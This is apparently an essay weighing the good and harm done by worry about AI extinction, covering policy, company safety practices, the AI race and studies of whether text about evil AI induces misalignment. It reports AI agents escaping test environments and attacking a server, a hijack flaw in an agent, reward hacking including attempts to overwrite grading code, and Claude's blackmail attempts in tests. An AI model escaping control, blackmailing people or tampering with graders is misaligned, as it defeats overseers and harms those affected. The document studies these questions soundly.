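Fear of AI doom has clearly diverted money and people, but more likely from other causes than from other work on AI. Open Philanthropy's other large programmes were in areas such as global health and farm animal welfare. Without its concern about superintelligence, it would probably have spent more on malaria nets and little of the money on audits of hiring software. Similarly, 80,000 Hours had also promoted careers in areas such as global health before it decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people work on the arrival of human-level AI.

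This makes a different criticism more convincing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* contains the complaint that wealthy groups in rich countries try to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Someone who catches malaria because a donor funded AI research instead has a stronger claim to have lost out than either group of AI researchers in the dispute. Whether the donor was wrong depends on how large the risk is and whether the research reduces it.

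A limited number of researchers could work on either problem, and companies have a fixed number of staff to test each model before release, so the two concerns could compete directly for their time. No one seems to have measured how many people have moved from one kind of work to the other.

### Rules that would serve both

The two groups want many of the same rules. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price adds that early decisions about a technology often limit later ones, so a country that can't enforce rules on today's AI will probably struggle with stronger systems. Loi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion starting from current harms. They outline a sequence in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate can't deal with an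 existential threat.

Liability is the clearest case of agreement. Gebru wants courts to hold AI companies responsible under existing laws, Kapoor and Narayanan want them to be liable for what their agents do, and Bengio wants them to carry liability insurance. A company that expects to pay for a wrongful arrest or a hacked server has a reason to test its products more carefully, and some of that care should carry over to more dangerous systems. Liability can't directly deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, so it reduces that risk only if the small failures and the catastrophic one have the same causes.

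Incident reporting could also help both people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harm. If OpenAI had been required to report its escaped agents in May 2026, other companies could have checked their own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could use the same system to spot a brand of face-recognition software that repeatedly leads to wrongful arrests. But much depends on what the law counts as an incident. California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it doesn't require companies to report a wrongful arrest. If a legislature passes such a law and decides it has done enough, it has been distracted from present harm in the way the critics describe.

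People worried about extinction and people worried about present harms both want outside experts to have access to models for testing before release. But checking whether a model discriminates against job applicants takes different skills from checking whether it can break out of a test environment, so a government that opens one testing institute has to decide which experts to hire. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models also miss many present harms, since a hiring program or a face-recognition system can be small and cheap. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he said it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised models.

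The two concerns sometimes lead people to support opposite policies. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine it for bias, and small firms can use it without depending on a large AI company. But anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't take it back. People who mainly fear corporate power tend to favour publication, while those who mainly fear engineered viruses or loss of control tend to oppose it.

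A ban on training more capable models best fits the fear of extinction, but it would do the least for people whom AI harms today. It would prevent new systems from adding to the damage, but the software that led to the wrongful arrest would stay in use. Negotiating and enforcing a ban would also take far more government time than a reporting rule. The distraction argument is therefore strongest against the most ambitious plans for preventing doom, and very weak against liability or incident reporting that covers small harms as well as large ones.

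## Has the worry done more good than harm so far?

Apart from any distraction they have caused, people worried about AI doom have founded companies, helped write laws and paid for research. Some of this has probably made AI safer, and some has probably brought dangerous AI closer.

Nobody can measure how much the worry has changed the chance of extinction, and because of the preparedness paradox, the absence of a catastrophe proves nothing either way. But researchers can often find out who did something, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether it would have happened anyway, as a law passed after a famous warning might have.

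### Government testers and independent evaluators

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots, partly because it wanted Britain to have its own. Two months later it chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had just written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". He recruited Bengio as an adviser and concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week and later hired Christiano to lead the institute's safety work.

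The British funding came before the Statement on AI Risk, and ministers would probably have set up some sort of AI unit because of ChatGPT alone. The worriers mostly influenced what the unit did. The framework for managing AI risk that the US standards agency published in January 2023 was largely about making systems reliable, fair and private. Without people like Hogarth and Christiano, governments would probably have taken much longer to start testing whether a model can help make a virus or escape control.

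The tests have had some practical results. In 2025 the American institute found a way for an attacker to take over the computer that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. It was an ordinary security hole that OpenAI might have found anyway.

METR owes even more to the worry. It began in 2022 as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Before GPT-4's release, the team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money. Hardly anyone else was offering such tests. Without METR's investigation in August 2026, the public would know much less about OpenAI's escaped agents.

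Worry has also led people to fund safety research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) lists the grants OpenAI began giving in 2023 for work on the safety of superhuman AI, and Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists jointly fund. Worry clearly motivated this funding, since nobody pays for research on controlling superhuman AI unless they think it may need controlling. But Marcus complains that none of the research has produced a "demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem", and Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet for superintelligence supports him.

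### Company safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy", based on an idea from the people who now run METR. Under the policy, the company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It tests new models for these abilities and promises to add stronger safeguards before releasing any that have them. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that.

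These policies have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. The company added filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and tightened its protection against theft of the model.

Amodei thinks good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is assessing his own strategy. The British government had also asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, which may explain the timing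 of other companies' policies just as well.

The weakness of the policies is that companies write them, interpret them and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. None of these policies kept the agents inside their test environments in 2026.

### Laws in Europe and California

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* lists two laws, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, among the signs of progress that worriers point to. The worriers have a much stronger claim to credit for SB 53.

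The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few politicians had heard of AI doom. The draft sorted uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, by risk, and hardly covered general-purpose models. That year, the Future of Life Institute began lobbying to include them. The final law, passed in 2024, places extra duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the model for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

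The worriers' ideas appear in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, where lawmakers mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Bengio led one of the expert groups that drafted the Act's code of practice, which includes loss of control among four dangers that companies must always assess. But Gebru and the AI Now Institute also campaigned for the EU to cover general-purpose models, because of harms the models were already causing, and ChatGPT would have made such models hard to leave out. Without the worriers, Europe would probably still have rules for large models, but with much less in them about loss of control.

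California's law has a clearer history. The Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The state senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, drew on their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report the most serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The law would probably not exist if nobody had been worried.

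SB 53 has had few measurable results so far. It took effect in January 2026 and did not prevent the summer's break-ins. It requires a report when a loss of control causes death or injury, but the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers, may have applied. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions.

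### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

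The accord came three weeks after Coxon's thread and 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, which suggests his essay had some influence. But the break-ins had already embarrassed the industry, and a president who disliked binding rules might have wanted a voluntary agreement even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The timing alone can't show which of these mattered most.

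### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the company was not responding to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Anthropic would wait longer if it needed to. The company also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

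The six-week delay is one of the clearest cases of a company accepting a setback because of the worry. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can also suit a company that is short of chips or behind schedule, so it would help if the embedded evaluators confirmed the reason.

Anthropic's delay of its big training run probably postponed dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept looking for better methods during the delay, with help from the models they already had, and can use whatever they found when the run starts.

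The waiting period matters more if the company keeps using it, because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates its effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). Amodei has proposed a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimate by | What arrives later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
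| Six-week training delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
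| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

Even the 126 days are only about a third of a year, and Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates are not independent, and that group has revised its forecasts sharply this year. But even if the estimate for the training delay were ten times too low, the delay would have gained less than a month.

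The delay has benefits besides extra time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, a thief or a rival government is less likely to get a dangerous model, whenever one is developed. Christiano asked companies to stop improving their training methods for much the same reason. Lifland welcomes the waiting period partly because it lets a company practise slowing down.

### Did the worriers start the race?

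In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI of roughly human ability.) Altman was needling a critic, but he supported the claim by saying that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In one interview, he put the chance of extinction at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and called AI his number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute organised. But worry was only one of several motives. Both men also hoped that AI would transform science, and Hassabis had wanted to build it for years.

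The worry mattered more at OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk in an email that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Szilard had reasoned in much the same way about Germany and the atomic bomb. Altman and Musk had both publicly called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence, and they launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

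Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they feared AI and wanted to build it more carefully. Its first investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both of whom fund work on existential risk. Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the plan, because a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to Lifland and colleagues, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by November 2026 even more than expected. AI 2027, which was written as a warning, had predicted that much of a speedup five months later.

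Amodei's defence is that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters a great deal how carefully the leading ones do it. He also said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and could have started the commercial race then. OpenAI started it that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed it by only a few months.

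Others would certainly have built advanced AI without the worriers. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and Google, Facebook and Baidu all had large AI laboratories that were not founded out of fear. But Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 and kept it from the public, partly to protect its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google hurried to release a rival and merged its two main AI laboratories. OpenAI therefore probably brought the race forward by several months to several years, and fear of AI was one of the main reasons OpenAI existed.

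### A safety technique that sold chatbots

The technique that made chatbots pleasant to use also came from people who worried about AI. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on human feedback. They were working on the safety problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want.

In their method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to give each clip a score, r, that predicts the person's choices. It takes the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B to be

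1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the network predicts that the person will choose A about 88% of the time. The original system then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip.

A few years later OpenAI applied the method to language models. GPT-3 often continued a user's question with more questions, because it had learned only to predict text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to answers from GPT-3, although the new model was more than 100 times smaller. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same technique.

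Critics within the safety movement therefore blame this research for the boom. Christiano replied in an early 2023 essay that it probably had little effect on overall progress. He argued that companies would soon have found something similar, and that researchers need to solve simple versions of the alignment problem before they can study harder ones. He has a point, since a company can also get useful answers by showing a model examples of good ones, as Google's researchers did in 2021. Companies also use human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Without it, chatbots might have arrived only a little later and behaved worse.

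### Do warnings attract investment?

Marcus makes the broadest accusation. In September 2026 he wrote that the net effect of a decade of "Doomer" talk had been to make the frontier companies "wealthier and more powerful". Whenever worriers scream that AI will kill everyone, he says, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself, and suspects that helping OpenAI and Anthropic will prove to be one of humanity's worst mistakes.

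Other critics made similar claims that month. O'Connell (2026) argued in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us all* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for capital. Marx (2026) argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors.

It makes sense that warnings about AI would attract investors, because a machine that could end the world could presumably also make a lot of money. The history of Safe Superintelligence supports this idea. Sutskever founded the company after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and within months it raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. Its investors put in money because they believed that superintelligence was possible and that Sutskever could build it, and the warnings had helped to spread the belief that it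 was possible.

The timing of the largest deals gives less support to the idea that warnings about AI drove investment. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, after ChatGPT's success but before both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Companies whose leaders dismissed the danger also raised or spent huge sums, including Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, and the French company Mistral. ChatGPT's success explains these investments better than the warnings do.

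Marcus's claim about the early years is better supported. When DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were new and had little to sell, people who took superintelligence seriously were an important source of money and staff for them. There is no similar evidence for his claim that each new warning brings in billions. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could start to test that claim by checking whether the price rises or falls when its staff give warnings.

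Warnings may also lead to bad laws. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who complained that Coxon gave no "actual proof and receipts" and that such vague posts would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini agrees that Coxon should have been more specific but thinks he made it easier for other researchers to speak up. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan of the White House, who is on the opposite side politically, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful". Neither Lorenz nor Krishnan named a law that had done harm.

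### Can stories about bad AI make AI behave badly?

Language models learn from text, including thousands of stories and essays in which AI lies, schemes and kills people. Turner (2025) warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained to predict such text may come to behave that way. If he is right, people who write about AI doom are helping to cause what they fear. Researchers can test this accusation experimentally, unlike most of the others.

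In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating. The team had Claude write two large sets of made-up documents, one saying that Claude often cheats and the other saying that it never does. The documents discuss cheating but don't demonstrate it. The team then trained models on one set or the other.

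What a model reads about itself can change what it does. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of tasks at baseline, 9.1% after reading that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after reading that Claude never cheats. For a smaller model, the rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%.

But Hu and colleagues used an enormous amount of text, about 150 million tokens all about Claude's cheating, and trained the models on it three times. When they added realistic post-training, the later stage in which a company teaches its model to be helpful and honest, the worst effects almost disappeared, including attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's work. Slight increases in milder cheating remained. In one of the models they tested, training on the text never increased cheating.

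Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary internet text, and a second on text with nearly everything about AI removed. For two more, the team added invented documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

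The team then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, a model designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude wrote this question from a passage in AI 2027. The invented documents covered the situations in the first group of questions below, but not those in the second.

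| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad AI raised misaligned answers by only six points in the situations they described, and didn't raise them elsewhere. A model choosing at random would give misaligned answers about 50% of the time, so a score of 51% doesn't suggest a strong tendency to choose them. The stories of good AI had a far larger effect.

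The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI does harm. But the filter removed neutral and friendly text about AI as well as frightening text, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from warnings. The team also trained each kind of model only once, because training is expensive, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

After post-training, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained only on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour, which made that behaviour easier to train away. However, when the team added the stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. Most of the benefit from stories of good AI also lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those stories gave misaligned answers 9%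 of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of the same idea on a stronger model, similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study.

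The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. On most of the conversation tests, the copy trained on text about bad AI behaved about as well as the copy trained on text about good AI. It did worse on a test of blackmail and better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, all three had similar average scores. The researchers suspect that training on text about misbehaviour may sometimes help a model learn to avoid it, but they have no firm explanation.

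Anthropic then seemed to blame fiction for Claude's attempts at blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as tracing the behavior mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner's report for Euronews has an equally definite headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026).

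The experiments in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) support a weaker conclusion. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the blackmail or had failed to remove something the model learned earlier. They ran a smaller version of the post-training, which reduced the bad behaviour only slightly, and concluded that most of it came from pretraining. But pretraining text also includes many accounts of people blackmailing each other, in novels and court reports. The researchers did not train a model without the evil-AI stories to see whether the blackmail stopped.

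Training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AI, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. With other improvements to training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. That doesn't prove that evil-AI stories caused the problem, because training can correct a behavior without revealing where it came from.

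The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has an obvious interest in whether writing about misaligned AI makes misalignment more likely. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does, and that anything the group writes is "a drop in the ocean". It adds that companies can remove such text from the training data if it turns out to matter, and that if bad stories can make AI worse, good ones should make it better.

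The later experiments mostly support them. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of stories about AI behaving badly during pretraining, enough to fill nearly 40,000 books, and the model's answers barely changed. One more warning would therefore make almost no difference. All the existing text about AI might have a combined effect, but companies choose their models' training data and can add stories about AI behaving well far more easily than everyone else can stop discussing the danger. Nobody has yet run the full experiment on a model as capable as those that broke out in 2026.

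### Which effects did the worry cause?

The table separates changes with evidence that the warnings caused them from changes that only came after the warnings. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened without the warnings.

| Effect | Evidence that the worry caused it | Without the worry |
|---|---|---|
| METR and tests for loss of control | Strong: worried researchers started them | Few such tests, and later |
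| Government testing institutes | Good for what they test, weaker for their existence | AI units with other priorities |
| Company policies on catastrophic risk | Strong: worried staff and evaluators devised them | Ordinary product rules |
| California's SB 53 | Strong: it grew out of the worriers' own bill | Probably no such law yet |
| EU rules for the largest models | Partial: present-harm campaigners wanted rules too | Rules with less about loss of control |
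| Anthropic's training delay | Good: the company gave safety as its reason | Training starts in November |
| White House accord | Mostly timing | Unclear, because of the break-ins |
| Founding of OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong: the founders said so | A slower race, led by Google |
| Founding of DeepMind | Partial: one motive among several | Perhaps a later start |
| Training from human feedback | Strong for the invention, weak for the boom | Similar methods soon afterwards |
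| Investment since 2023 | Mostly timing | Much the same, because of ChatGPT |
| Worse behaviour from text about bad AI | Experiments, with small and mixed effects | Slightly better-behaved early models |

It is hard to say whether the worry has done more good than harm, because it helped produce both the precautions and the race. If the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic brought dangerous AI forward by one year, the companies would need about 146 delays like Anthropic's latest, at 2.5 days each, to make up for that year. But without the worriers, the same technology might have arrived a few years later with no METR, hardly any alignment researchers and no company that had ever promised to hold a model back. The extra years would have helped little if nobody had used them to prepare.

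The evidence so far is more useful for deciding which kinds of action to repeat. Independent tests, incident reports and security work have taken few resources and have sometimes found real problems. Starting a company to build dangerous AI before someone less careful does has a much worse record. People worried about AI have done this at least twice since 2015, and each time they added a competitor to the race they wanted to make safer.
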